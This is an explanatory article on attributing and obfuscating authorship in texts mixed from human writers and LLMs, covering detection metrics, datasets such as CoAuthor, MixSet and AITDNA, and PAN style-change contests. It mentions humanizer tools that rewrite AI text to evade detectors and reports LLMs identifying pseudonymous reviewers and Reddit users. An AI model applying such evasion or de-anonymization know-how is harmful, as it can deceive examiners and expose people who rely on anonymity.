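# Identifying and Hiding the Authors of Texts Written by Several People and AI Models

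## Attribution, obfuscation and texts with several authors

Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text from the text itself. Authorship obfuscation is the task of changing a text so that nobody can identify its author, while keeping its meaning. Both draw on stylometry, the measurement of writing style, which scholars once did by hand and now mostly do with software. Researchers developed both tasks for texts with a single author, but many texts now have several. Colleagues may take turns writing a document, and a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned to predict text, may write the ending or revise the whole document. A mixed text is a text with more than one author, human or AI.

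### Formal definitions

*Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2022), a survey of methods for handling text from AI models, defines both an attributor and an obfuscator. An attributor is a function $F$ that takes a text $t$ and returns an author $k$, who may be a person or a model, so that $F(t) = k$. An obfuscator is a function $O$ that turns $t$ into a slightly different text, $t^*$. It succeeds if the attributor no longer returns the true author, so that $F(t^*) \neq k$, and the difference between $t$ and $t^*$ is negligible. Uchendu and colleagues distinguish obfuscation from the wider class of adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input that make a classifier fail. An adversarial attack may damage the meaning or alter the style in only one place, whereas obfuscation has to preserve the meaning and change the style consistently.

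Under this definition, a text is hidden only from a particular attributor $F$, and a better attributor may still identify the author. Any wrong answer also counts as success, even if it names an innocent colleague. Obfuscation must also preserve the text's meaning, which limits how much anyone can hide, because some clues to an author lie in the content. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave published peer reviews to several LLMs and asked for the reviewer's name. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own papers and for 17% of the rest. Rewording a review does not remove the clue in its citations if the citations stay.

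Authorship verification is the narrower problem of deciding whether two texts have the same author. Forensic linguists face this problem in casework, and *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) phrases it as "Are these texts by the same person?" Verification suits mixed texts because it needs no list of candidate authors, so an analyst can compare one paragraph with the next and look for a mismatch.

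Attribution usually needs a list of candidate authors. The list is a closed set if it is certain to include the true author and an open set if it may not. An open-set method must therefore allow the answer "none of these". For example, if an outside consultant wrote a passage and the analyst has samples only from two employees, a closed-set method will attribute it to one of the employees.

AI-text detection, which estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, is attribution with exactly two candidates. Uchendu and colleagues treat it this way and liken it to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. PAN, a workshop series on text forensics that runs the field's main competition, held authorship verification contests for years. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes PAN's AI-detection task as the successor to those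 contests. A detector with two candidates is also a closed-set method, so it has no natural label for a paragraph that a person drafted and a model reworded.

### Four problems and a class called "human"

Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, sort the field into four problems of increasing difficulty:

1. Human-written text attribution: which person wrote this text?
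2. LLM-generated text detection: did a person or an LLM write it?
3. LLM-generated text attribution: which LLM wrote it, if a person did not?
4. Human-LLM co-authored text attribution: did a person write it, or an LLM, or both?

Huang and colleagues list 21 datasets that contain LLM writing, of which all support detection, six support attribution to a particular LLM, and only three support work on co-authored text. Much of the work on co-authored text sorts whole documents into human, LLM and mixed, and the choice of categories affects every later step.

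Most of these studies put all human writers in a single class. TuringBench, an early benchmark, has about 10,000 news articles by people, all under one label, and about 10,000 from each of 19 text generators, which are labelled separately. Other studies use one human class beside six LLMs. Researchers group people together because human writing varies more than machine writing does, which makes a single class easier to set up. A few studies use several human classes, but on a small scale. One dataset has seven, along with three LLMs. Huang and colleagues object that using a single human class discards the differences between people that attribution was meant to find. This is a serious problem for mixed texts, because if two people wrote alternate paragraphs, a method with one human class will report a single author throughout.

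LLMs have begun to break this pattern. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 each of 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, with no candidate list, web access or writing samples. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. This is open-set attribution of human-written text from a single document. It works for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories whose writers' names it did not recognize. Most people who write reports at work have published little, so such a method can still do little more than label their text as human-written.

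### Three ways to share a text

In an invented example, Marta and Joel, two colleagues at the city council, draft a forty-sentence report on a trial of bicycle parking at a railway station and finish it with an LLM. How hard it is to tell who wrote what depends on how they divide the work among themselves and the LLM.

In the simplest case, several authors write consecutive segments. A segment is a continuous stretch by one author, and a boundary is the point where two segments meet. If Marta writes the background, Joel writes up the counts, and the LLM reads both and adds a conclusion, the report has three segments and two boundaries. Researchers can produce such texts easily. For *DAMASHA* (2025), a study of detection in mixed texts, they cut the end off a human text and had a model complete it, or cut off the beginning and had a model write a new one. PAN sets the corresponding task for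 human authors each year, asking participants to "identify all positions where the writing style changes," as Bevendorff and colleagues put it.

Now suppose that Marta and Joel write the report and the LLM suggests occasional sentences, which they accept or reject. These scattered insertions create short segments and many boundaries. The best-known record of people writing like this is CoAuthor, a dataset of 1,445 stories and essays by 63 writers who could ask GPT-3, an early LLM, for suggestions. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) uses it to test sentence-by-sentence detection. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that, on average, writers asked for suggestions 11.8 times per text and accepted 72.3% of them, yet still wrote 72.6% of the words. Some texts in *LLMTrace* (2025) are mixed further, in a "checkered"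 pattern where a human editor wrote or edited every second sentence of an AI text.

Inserted text can begin or end in the middle of a sentence. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* that a method which works sentence by sentence cannot find such a boundary. They therefore label each token, a word or piece of a word, with 0 if a person wrote it and 1 if an LLM did.

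Layered authorship is different because one author rewrites another's words. Joel writes, "We counted 212 bikes on the Tuesday, which is loads more than we'd planned for." Marta asks the LLM to polish the report, and the sentence becomes "On Tuesday, staff recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure." Marta then changes "staff" back to "we". Joel supplied the observation, the LLM most of the wording and Marta one word, so no boundary in the text separates their contributions. Labeling each token 0 or 1 fails here too, because the number 212 is Joel's but the LLM built the sentence around it.

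*MixDetect* (2026), a method for measuring AI editing, covers a range from minor grammar correction to substantial rewriting. *D2C-Routing* (2026) notes that a document may contain a person's content in AI-polished wording or AI content that a person has reworded, and that a single score for how AI-like the text looks cannot distinguish the two. The same problem arises in peer review, where *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) asks whether an LLM only put a reviewer's own criticism into words or contributed a scientific judgement of its own.

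Layering happens in research papers as well. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, began with a question its author asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro. The author judged the model's response, the model criticised, the author revised, and this continued until the manuscript was finished. The author takes sole responsibility for the paper and argues that contributing to a text and being its author are separate roles. A detector has to reconstruct that history from the finished prose alone.

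Uchendu and colleagues anticipated much of this for texts written only by models. Several models might work in parallel, each writing a segment of a long text. They might also work in sequence, each adding a layer by improving on the last one's output. At the time, Uchendu and colleagues knew of no study of attribution or obfuscation in either setting. A real document, such as the parking report, could combine all of these arrangements in an afternoon.

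### What the methods measure

Most methods rely on one or more of three signals. The oldest is the stylometric count, in which software tallies features such as function words ("of", "the", "but"), commas, contractions, sentence lengths and the variety of the vocabulary, and compares the profile with known samples. Joel's "we'd" and "loads" would help to distinguish his writing from Marta's if she avoids contractions and likes long sentences. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entry in the PAN competition, uses 44 such measurements to detect AI text, including word and paragraph counts and the proportions of punctuation and contractions. The team chose only measurements that keep their meaning in any genre. In a related task, features tied to particular AI models had looked strong in training but never appeared in text from an unfamiliar domain.

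A person can inspect counts, and they do well on small collections. Uchendu and colleagues describe a classifier built on such features that beat neural networks at telling one human class and eight generators apart, with about a thousand texts for each. On the larger TuringBench, however, the neural model RoBERTa beat all the stylometric classifiers. Counts also need longer texts. Joel's sentence about the bicycles has one contraction and one comma, which is far too little for a profile, and segments in mixed texts are often that short.

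Another signal is how predictable the words are to a language model. Such a model reads a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. After "thank you for your", it might give "patience" a probability of 0.3 and "umbrella" almost none. LLMs write by drawing from these probabilities, so their text tends to contain fewer surprises than a person's. A detector called Fast-DetectGPT makes this into a formula. For each word it takes the logarithm of the probability of the word that actually appears, subtracts the average value that the model's own choices would have had at that point, and adds up the differences:

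$$\sum_{t} \left\{ \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\tilde{x}_t \mid x_{<t})\right] \right\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the word at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $q$ is the model's probability and $\tilde{x}_t$ is a word the model might have chosen instead. A high total suggests AI writing.

The sum covers the whole document, so it works poorly for mixed texts. Suppose that, after dividing by length, the LLM's conclusion in the parking report scores 3 and the human part scores 0. If the conclusion is a quarter of the report, the average is 0.75, which does not show where the AI writing is or even whether there is any. Lu and colleagues instead average over a small neighbourhood around each word. The signal also weakens as models change. GLTR, a 2019 tool that colours words by how predictable they are, raised people's accuracy at spotting AI text from 54% to 72%, but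 its automatic classifications of GPT-3 text were worse than random guessing.

Learned representations replace both kinds of calculation with a trained neural network, which converts a passage into a long list of numbers. Researchers train it on pairs of texts until it produces similar lists for texts by the same author and dissimilar lists for texts by different authors. To verify authorship, they measure how similar the lists for two new passages are. They don't have to decide in advance which features matter, but it is hard to tell what the numbers stand for, which is a problem if the result is to serve as evidence.

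These networks can also rely on topic instead of style. Huang and colleagues report that attribution tends to get worse when the known and disputed texts differ in subject or genre. In the parking report, the subject changes from planning history to bicycle counts exactly where Marta stops and Joel begins, so a network might mark the boundary correctly by detecting the change of subject rather than the change of style. To guard against this, the PAN organisers controlled for topic in their 2023 and 2024 test texts.

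### F1 and the false positive rate

Two measures of accuracy recur throughout the field. Suppose a detector examines 200 passages, 100 by people and 100 by an LLM, and flags 95 of them as AI writing. It is right about 90 and wrong about 5, and it misses 10 AI passages. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90/95, or 0.95. Its recall, the share of AI passages that it finds, is 90/100, or 0.90. F1 combines the two:

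$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.92$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The false positive rate is the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%.

If the same detector checks 1,000 human passages and 100 AI ones, it still finds 90 of the AI passages and flags 5% of the human ones, but 5% is now 50 passages. Precision drops to 90/140, or 0.64, and F1 to 0.75. F1 depends on the mixture in the test, so a score from a balanced test set is a poor guide to how the detector would score in a school where most pupils write their own essays. The false positive rate does not depend on the mixture, which is one reason to report it separately. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* contest used both measures.

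The best detectors now have very low false positive rates on whole documents. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 9,687 English documents written by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none as AI prose, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram labelled human, though some of these may contain AI text.

Detecting AI writing in a mixed text takes many small judgements, and each one is another chance for error. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human sentences, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sentence in a forty-sentence report with no AI writing is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33%. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* lists false positives, especially for people who write in a second language, among the main threats to AI-text detection.

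### Who wants authors found and who wants them hidden

Criminal investigators use attribution on terrorist threats and on suicide notes that a murderer may have written. Platforms use it to find hijacked accounts and fake reviews. Teachers and journal editors use it to look for plagiarism, where most texts are mixed because usually only part of a plagiarized document is copied. If the source is not available, an examiner can still search for a passage whose style differs from the rest, which is called intrinsic plagiarism detection. People who track misinformation want to know whether a model produced a text and, if so, which one, to trace a campaign to its origin.

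Obfuscation can protect people who would be in danger if others recognised them. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of an activist or whistleblower who wants to publish an opinion piece and first checks that no popular attribution tool leads back to her. Pseudonymous writers also want to avoid being identified, and they have a growing reason to use obfuscation. On Reddit, where most people use invented names, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of recent comments by people with more than 500 posts in the relevant forum over the past year, according to Desai and colleagues. The figure was 2% for people with no activity there in that year.

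People can use the same techniques to pass off AI text as their own, flood a shop with fake reviews or spread propaganda without being identified. Of the twenty commercial detectors that Huang and colleagues list, eleven also offer a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text to look human. PAN now treats text rewritten in this way as a separate category.

These interests can conflict within a mixed text. Suppose the parking report reveals that the council hid a safety problem, and Joel leaks it. Joel needs the section on the counts to be unrecognisable. Marta, who had no part in the leak, may need to show that she wrote only the background. If Joel runs the whole report through an LLM before sending it out, the rewriting protects Joel but also removes the evidence Marta needs.

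## Choosing what to label in a mixed text

Anyone who wants to know how much of the parking report an LLM wrote must first choose the form of the answer. It can be one label for the whole document, a choice among three classes (human, AI or mixed), a label for every sentence or word, or a number for the degree of AI involvement. This choice determines what counts as an error, and the same text can be labeled human under one scheme and AI under another.

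### One passage under four schemes

Take three sentences from the report whose history is known:

> The trial ran for six weeks at the north entrance. On Tuesday, we recorded 212 bicycles, well above the planned figure. These results suggest strong demand for secure cycle parking.

Marta wrote the opening sentence. Joel drafted the middle one as "We counted 212 bikes on the Tuesday, which is loads more than we'd planned for", the LLM polished it, and Marta changed "staff" back to "we". The LLM wrote the last sentence alone. In a word-by-word comparison, the edited middle sentence shares four words with Joel's draft ("we", "212", "the" and "planned") and has seven new ones. Counted this way, 14 of the passage's 30 words are human and 16 are AI.

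| Scheme | Output for the passage |
|---|---|
| One label | AI if the rule asks for half the words, human if it asks for 60% |
| Three classes | Mixed |
| Sentence or word labels | By sentence: human, AI, AI. By word: 14 human, 16 AI |
| Degree of AI involvement | 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

A single label for a whole text suits a platform hunting for networks of fake accounts, where a machine probably wrote each post in full. In a mixed text, it doesn't show which passages are AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 rated a file containing a French journal article 93% human. The article openly credits many passages to ChatGPT. The total may be fair, since the file also contained references and editorial matter, but some of the ChatGPT passages were in segments that Pangram marked as human with high confidence.

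"Mixed" is the correct class for the parking passage, but it would also be correct if the LLM had only fixed a comma. *D2C-Routing* instead uses four classes that separately record whether a human or an AI supplied the content and the wording. Applied to single sentences, these classes would mark Joel's polished sentence as human content in AI wording and the last sentence as AI in both. *ARB* (2026), a set of rewritten texts for testing detectors, is based on the same idea that a single label for the origins of content and wording obscures what a detector has to recognise.

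Sentence and word labels show where the AI writing is, so a reader can decide whether it matters. They work badly on layered text such as Joel's sentence, where "well above" expresses his main point but counts as the LLM's. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for scoring AI edits, calls sentence labels ill-posed for such text. In the French tests, some sentences also changed category when only the text around them changed. Their origin was the same both times, so one of the two labels must have been wrong.

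A degree score avoids drawing a line. For *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* (2025), researchers took academic texts with varying amounts of human input, divided them into two classes at several different points, and trained RoBERTa on each version. Accuracy was inadequate wherever they made the cut. *MixDetect* builds its score from single words. A word kept from the draft scores 0, an inserted word scores 1, and a substituted word scores more the further its meaning is from the original. If the seven new words in Joel's sentence average 0.4, the whole passage scores

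$$S = Q \times M = \frac{16}{30} \times \frac{9 \times 1 + 7 \times 0.4}{16} \approx 0.39$$

where $Q$ is the share of words edited and $M$ is the average strength of those edits. A text in which an LLM had changed every word by 0.39 would get the same $S$, which is why *MixDetect* also reports $Q$ and $M$ separately.

A degree score can miss deletions. *MixDetect* has no label for a word that an editor removed. Thai and colleagues use two measures, and one of them, the share of phrases in the edited text that resemble a phrase in the draft, does not change when an LLM only shortens the text. If the LLM cut Joel's remark that it rained on four days of the trial, neither the labels nor this measure would show the edit.

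### Does polished text count as AI text?

Researchers disagree about how to label sentences like Joel's. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of LLM-generated text in the literature. One definition they quote covers any text a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a paragraph after a grammar check. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) restricts the term to machine output without significant modifications, and notes that researchers tended to classify revised text by the extent of the changes and the intent behind them.

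One argument for defining AI text broadly is that a narrow definition is easier to evade. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao et al., 2024) labels all mixed text as AI in its two-class tests, and gives the example of a student who alters a few words of an AI essay to escape detection. But the same label also applies to human emails and blog posts in which GPT-4 only corrected spelling or word choice.

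The main objection concerns who did the thinking. Geng and Poibeau describe a researcher who writes in a second language and uses an LLM to translate or refine a manuscript about original research. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of social media posts during disasters, gives a more urgent case. A victim may use an LLM to correct or translate a call for help, while someone else types a false rumour unaided, so a filter that rejects AI text could block the call for help and let the rumour through. Such uses of LLMs are common. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that users asked the model to change their own text in about two-thirds of writing requests.

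Editing and generating also appear to leave different traces. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, took 1,000 human documents and had three LLMs edit each one with 31 prompts, at three requested strengths. They analysed 273,420 of the edited texts. Text that LLMs generated from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text, by about two standard deviations, and spread its word use more evenly, by about one standard deviation. Edited text had a slightly more varied vocabulary than its draft but a less even spread, and the biggest change was in lexical density, the share of words that carry content. This counts against treating polishing as a small amount of generation. Whether a university should allow polishing is a separate question, which depends on what an assignment is meant to test.

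### Separating the record from the rule

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, redefine the task so that the facts and the policy no longer share one label. The facts are the text's genesis, a record that marks each token as human, AI or mixed and keeps the prompt behind every token an LLM touched. The policy is a "notion", a rule that cuts the text into spans and labels each one human or AI. Most of their rules use a threshold $\tau$:

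$$M^{\tau}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} \text{AI} & \text{if } \mathrm{ar}(\mathbf{x}) \geq \tau \\ \text{human} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{ar}(\mathbf{x})$ is the share of tokens in the span $\mathbf{x}$ labelled AI. Tokens labelled mixed, such as a person's words after an LLM has corrected them, do not count as AI. If the seven new words in Joel's sentence are AI, the share in the parking passage is 16/30, or 53%. If they are mixed, it is 9/30, or 30%. At $\tau = 0.5$, the passage is therefore AI in the first case and human in the second. People can still disagree about whether polished text counts as AI, but the labels make that choice explicit.

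Dycke and colleagues distinguish seven notions of what to label. Two apply the threshold, one to whole documents and one to sentences. A third uses no threshold and divides the text into a fixed number of alternating human and AI passages, placed to mismatch the record on as few tokens as possible. An intent-based notion flags AI sentences only if the prompt behind them broke a rule, and a content-based notion flags them only if the sentences themselves broke one. The remaining two don't use the record and instead compare the text with a reference collection, either human writing in general or earlier work by the same author.

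Dycke and colleagues built AITDNA to test these notions. Ninety-nine people took part in sessions of four writing tasks, and a text editor logged every change. They wrote alone in the first task. In each of the others, they worked with one of five LLMs, which could continue the text or revise a selected part. Dycke and colleagues discarded any text with a long paste from outside the editor, kept 362 of 452, and then ran ten detectors. For the intent rule, they allowed only AI sentences that came from requests to polish language. For the content rule, they forbade AI sentences that answered the assignment directly or supplied a key idea.

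| What counts as AI | Median F1 of the detectors | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents at least half AI | 0.743 | 0.908 | 0.932 |
| Sentences at least half AI | 0.688 | 0.869 | 0.850 |
| AI sentences with forbidden content | 0.537 | 0.448 | 0.436 |
| AI sentences from a forbidden request | 0.447 | 0.255 | 0.250 |

The median score of 0.743 for documents is what a program would get by calling every document AI. Most of the freely available detectors came close to doing that, with false positive rates of 96% or more. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram had rates of 11.5% and 15.5%. Some of these false positives come from the scoring, which treated every answer other than "human" as AI. A text with 30% AI words counts as human at $\tau = 0.5$, so the scoring marked a detector wrong for correctly calling it mixed.

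The commercial detectors do worst on the last two rows because they respond to AI wording, some of which these rules permit. A detector that picks up polishing will flag sentences the policy allows. Such a tool is unlikely to be much use to an examiner who permits grammar help but forbids borrowed arguments, even if it scores well on whole documents.

The threshold $\tau$ matters almost as much as the notion. With a simple detector based on word probabilities, moving $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.5 changed F1 by 0.07 on AITDNA and by up to 0.8 on another dataset. If two papers report F1 without stating $\tau$, their scores may not measure the same thing.

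AITDNA is also artificial in some ways. Participants had about ten minutes per text, had to use the LLM in three of the four tasks, and worked without the chat window that most people use. The average share of AI words, 51%, is partly due to those instructions. Dycke and colleagues could not test the notion based on an author's earlier work, because most participants contributed only one text of their own.

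### How researchers make labelled mixed texts

Documents seldom come with a record of who wrote each word, so researchers either log people as they write or manufacture the mixture.

*CoAuthor* (Lee, Liang and Yang, 2022) is the older of the two logged collections. Crowd workers wrote a story or an essay from one of twenty prompts, working with GPT-3 for at least ten minutes per session. Pressing the tab key brought up five suggestions. If the writer chose one, the editor added it to the end of the text, where the writer could change it. The software recorded every insertion, deletion and cursor movement with its time, so the label for each word comes from the log. The sessions produced 830 stories and 615 essays, averaging 418 words. Writers could ask GPT-3 to continue their text but not to revise it, so the collection is almost no use for studying how AI polishes text.

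One of the cheaper ways to make a mixed text is to have an LLM regenerate part of a human document. In *Towards Automatic Boundary Detection for Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Essay in Education* (2023), ChatGPT wrote parts of student essays, leaving one to three boundaries between human and AI text in each. About 65% of the sentences are AI-written. In *M4GT-Bench* (2024), an LLM finishes peer reviews and student essays that begin with human writing. Each text has a single boundary, and the human part makes up 0 to 50% of the words. *DAMASHA* also includes texts in which an LLM replaced random sentences.

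The other method applies an LLM to a finished draft. Zhang and colleagues' MixSet dataset has about 3,600 texts of 50 to 250 words. Two-thirds began as human writing, including emails, news stories, game reviews and paper abstracts. GPT-4 and Llama 2 each made four versions of 300 texts: one with changes to single words, one with restructured sentences, one with the first third kept and the rest generated, and one rewritten from the text's key points. The remaining third began as AI texts. Eight people edited 600 of them to make them read more naturally, and LLMs "humanized" another 600 by adding typos, grammatical mistakes, links and tags.

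MixSet labels each text by the procedure used to produce it, which does not guarantee what the text contains. Dycke and colleagues compared the drafts with the finished texts and found that some contain no AI words, although the two-class version labels all of them AI. Shan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how many words had changed in each edited text instead of relying on the editing strength they had requested.

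### What a detector can learn from the construction

Manufactured texts differ from logged ones in ways that a detector can exploit, most obviously in their clean boundaries. Dycke and colleagues counted an average of 2.75 boundaries per text in the hybrid student essays, against 20 in CoAuthor and 23 in AITDNA. A detector trained on the essays can learn to predict a few long blocks, and will then label the short insertions that people accept as part of the surrounding text. The way PAN's data on human authors combine passages raises a similar question.

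Fixed proportions give a detector another clue. If the boundaries in *M4GT-Bench* are spread evenly over the first half of the texts, a program that always guesses the quarter mark, without reading the words, will miss by only an eighth of the text on average. The same guess would be far off in a real report where the LLM wrote only the last paragraph.

A change of subject can also reveal a boundary, such as the one between Marta's text and Joel's. Suppose a researcher cuts the parking report after the bicycle counts and asks an LLM to finish it. The prompt doesn't mention the budget dispute that Marta was about to discuss, so the LLM writes about the general benefits of cycling. If Marta had asked for the conclusion herself, she would have mentioned the budget in her prompt or deleted the generic text.

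Some clues are leftover chatbot remarks. Zhang and colleagues removed phrases such as "Sure! Here's a possible completion" from their texts, and found similar remarks in earlier datasets. The links and typos in the humanized texts have the opposite effect and make detection harder. Detectors trained on the other MixSet operations did worst on these texts, which suggests they had learned signs of particular operations rather than of AI writing in general.

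The scores suggest that detectors learn how a dataset was constructed, though this is hard to prove for any given detector. With $\tau$ fixed at 0.5, no detector was best on all six datasets that Dycke and colleagues tested. Log Rank, which measures how highly a language model ranks each word among likely next words, scored an AI text above a human one 82.5% of the time on AITDNA and 47.7% on MixSet (guessing would give 50%). Detectors trained on labelled examples did better on the manufactured sets, though some of those sets overlap with their training data. The datasets also differ in genre and in the LLMs used, so construction is only one possible cause of the differences in scores.

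*CrisisFake* tests for this problem by searching the data for wording or formatting that goes with a label, then rerunning the experiment with those clues neutralised. Logged texts give a more direct check, but they are scarce. Dycke and colleagues consider 362 texts too few to train a detector but enough to test one. To check this, they drew 20 random samples of about that size from CoAuthor, and the ranking of the detectors stayed the same.

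## Finding where one human author gives way to another

Suppose a manager at the council wants to know where Marta's writing stops and Joel's begins in a version of the parking report that the LLM has not touched. Nobody logged the drafting, and the manager has no other writing by either of them. Style change detection looks for such boundaries by comparing parts of the document with one another. Researchers call it intrinsic because the comparison uses no other text. A program may place a change of writer after sentence 18, but it cannot name either writer. Researchers now use similar methods to find where an LLM takes over, although AI text has traces of its own.

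PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) suggests using style change detection to uncover plagiarism and gift authorship, where a paper credits someone who did not write it. Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025), in *Team "better_call_claude"*, suggest using it in the humanities, where many older texts grew as later writers reused and extended them, and scholars often do not know how many people contributed.

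### How a program looks for a boundary

The program first splits the text into sentences. A forty-sentence report has 39 places where the author could change, so the task becomes 39 yes-or-no questions. PAN assumes that a single author wrote each sentence, so its rules don't define a correct answer for a sentence that Joel drafted and Marta revised.

Next, the program turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Older systems used stylometric counts, and most recent ones use learned representations. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, trained the LLM Mistral-7B on Reddit posts, tweets, reviews, emails, blogs and fan fiction to represent each sentence with 1,536 numbers.

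The program then compares neighbours. It could simply measure how similar the two lists are, but Sung and colleagues train a small classifier on documents with known boundaries. If $e_i$ is the list for sentence $i$, the classifier computes

$$\hat{y}_i = \sigma\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_1\,[e_i;\ e_{i+1};\ |e_i - e_{i+1}|]\right)\right)$$

The square brackets join three lists into one: the first sentence, the second, and the size of the difference between them at each position. $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights that the classifier learns, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The program reports a boundary if $\hat{y}_i$ exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more of the real boundaries but also reports more false ones.

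Two sentences give very little evidence of whether the author has changed. Suppose Marta uses a contraction in one sentence out of ten and Joel in four out of ten. A sentence without a contraction favours Marta by only 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Five such sentences in a row favour her by $1.5^5$, or about 7.6 to 1, if each is independent of the others. Many systems therefore use more than the two sentences that meet at a possible boundary. Sung and colleagues add a block of two to seven sentences from each side. Schmidt and colleagues use the whole document, passing the sentence lists through a network (a BiLSTM) that processes them forwards and backwards, so that the list for each sentence also reflects the sentences around it.

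A wide window can hide a short segment. If Joel inserted two sentences into Marta's background section, a window of six sentences on each side of his first boundary would contain only Marta's writing before the boundary, and four of the six sentences after it would also be hers.

### PAN's contests from 2016 to 2024

In 2016, the PAN contest asked participants to group the passages of a document by author, in one subtask without telling them how many authors there were. Schmidt and colleagues report that both entries measured style sentence by sentence and performed poorly. The organisers then made the task easier. In 2017 they asked whether a document had several authors and, if so, where the style changed, but this was still slightly too hard for the methods of the time. In 2018, as Kestemont, Tschuggnall and colleagues describe, participants only had to tell single-author texts from multi-author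 ones. The entry that came second that year used only the grammatical structure of the sentences, ignoring vocabulary.

The organisers then made the task harder again. In 2019 they also asked for the number of authors. In 2020 they asked participants to find changes between paragraphs, and one team entered a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, which easily beat the clustering methods. In 2021 participants also had to say which paragraphs shared an author. The best entry for that question went through the document in order, compared each paragraph with all the earlier ones, and assigned a new author whenever none matched. In 2022 PAN added changes between sentences. One team got a nearly perfect score that year by looking up information online, which defeated the purpose of an intrinsic task.

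By then a program could find many boundaries just by noticing a change of topic, which was a problem for the organisers. Such a program would report a false boundary where Marta turns from planning history to the budget, and miss a real one if Joel took over halfway through the budget discussion. To separate changes of topic from changes of author, Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) introduced three levels of difficulty in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2023*. Easy documents cover several topics, medium ones vary only a little in topic, and hard ones keep to a single topic. Schmidt and colleagues report that most entries that year scored above 0.9 on the easy documents and above 0.8 on the medium ones, but did much worse on the hard ones.

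The gap had narrowed a year later. Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2024*, report best scores of 0.991, 0.887 and 0.863 on the three levels. Some of the success on easier documents still came from differences in topic. On the easy and medium levels, one team assigned neighbouring paragraphs to the same author if they were very similar in meaning, whatever its neural networks had predicted. That rule suits documents in which different people discuss different things, but it would treat two colleagues who wrote alternate paragraphs about the same budget as one author.

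### The 2025 contest

In 2025 PAN returned to detecting changes of author between sentences. Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, took comments from four Reddit forums on world news, politics, history and legal advice. They removed quotations, links and emojis, split the comments into sentences, and computed one list of numbers for each sentence's style and another for its meaning. They used these lists to control how similar neighbouring sentences were when combining them into documents. Each difficulty level had 6,000 documents, with 4,200 for training, 900 for tuning and 900 for the final test. In the hard documents, the sentences share a topic and have similar styles.

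Twelve teams took part. The table shows five of them and a program that always answers "no change".

| Entry | Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wqd | DeBERTa, a neural language model, trained on the contest data | 0.958 | 0.823 | 0.830 |
| xxsu-team | DeBERTa, with extra training to separate different authors | 0.955 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| stylospies | Graphs of word order and grammar, plus stylometric counts and learned representations | 0.959 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
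| Schmidt and colleagues | Style representations read in the context of the whole document | 0.929 | 0.815 | 0.731 |
| Księżniak and colleagues | Neural models first trained to notice punctuation | 0.919 | 0.771 | 0.752 |
| Always "no change" | | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |

PAN's scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for "change" answers and the F1 for "no change" answers. Always answering "no change" earns 0 on the first and about 0.88 on the second, which gives 0.44. This score implies that about 22% of the places between sentences in the easy and medium documents are boundaries, and about 17% in the hard ones. A program that found 70% of the boundaries in the hard documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the other places would score about 0.83, the same as the winner.

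A different team came first at each level, but the two DeBERTa entries were practically tied. The stylospies team matched them on the easy documents and fell about 0.04 behind on the others. Its program took 103 minutes to process the hard test set, compared with eight minutes for wqd's and 50 seconds for Schmidt and colleagues'. Księżniak, Węcel and Sawiński (2025) first trained their models to detect marks such as question marks and quotation marks, and then to find boundaries. They beat Schmidt and colleagues on the hard documents, but their models could also learn other features in the second stage, so the result does not show how much learning punctuation helped.

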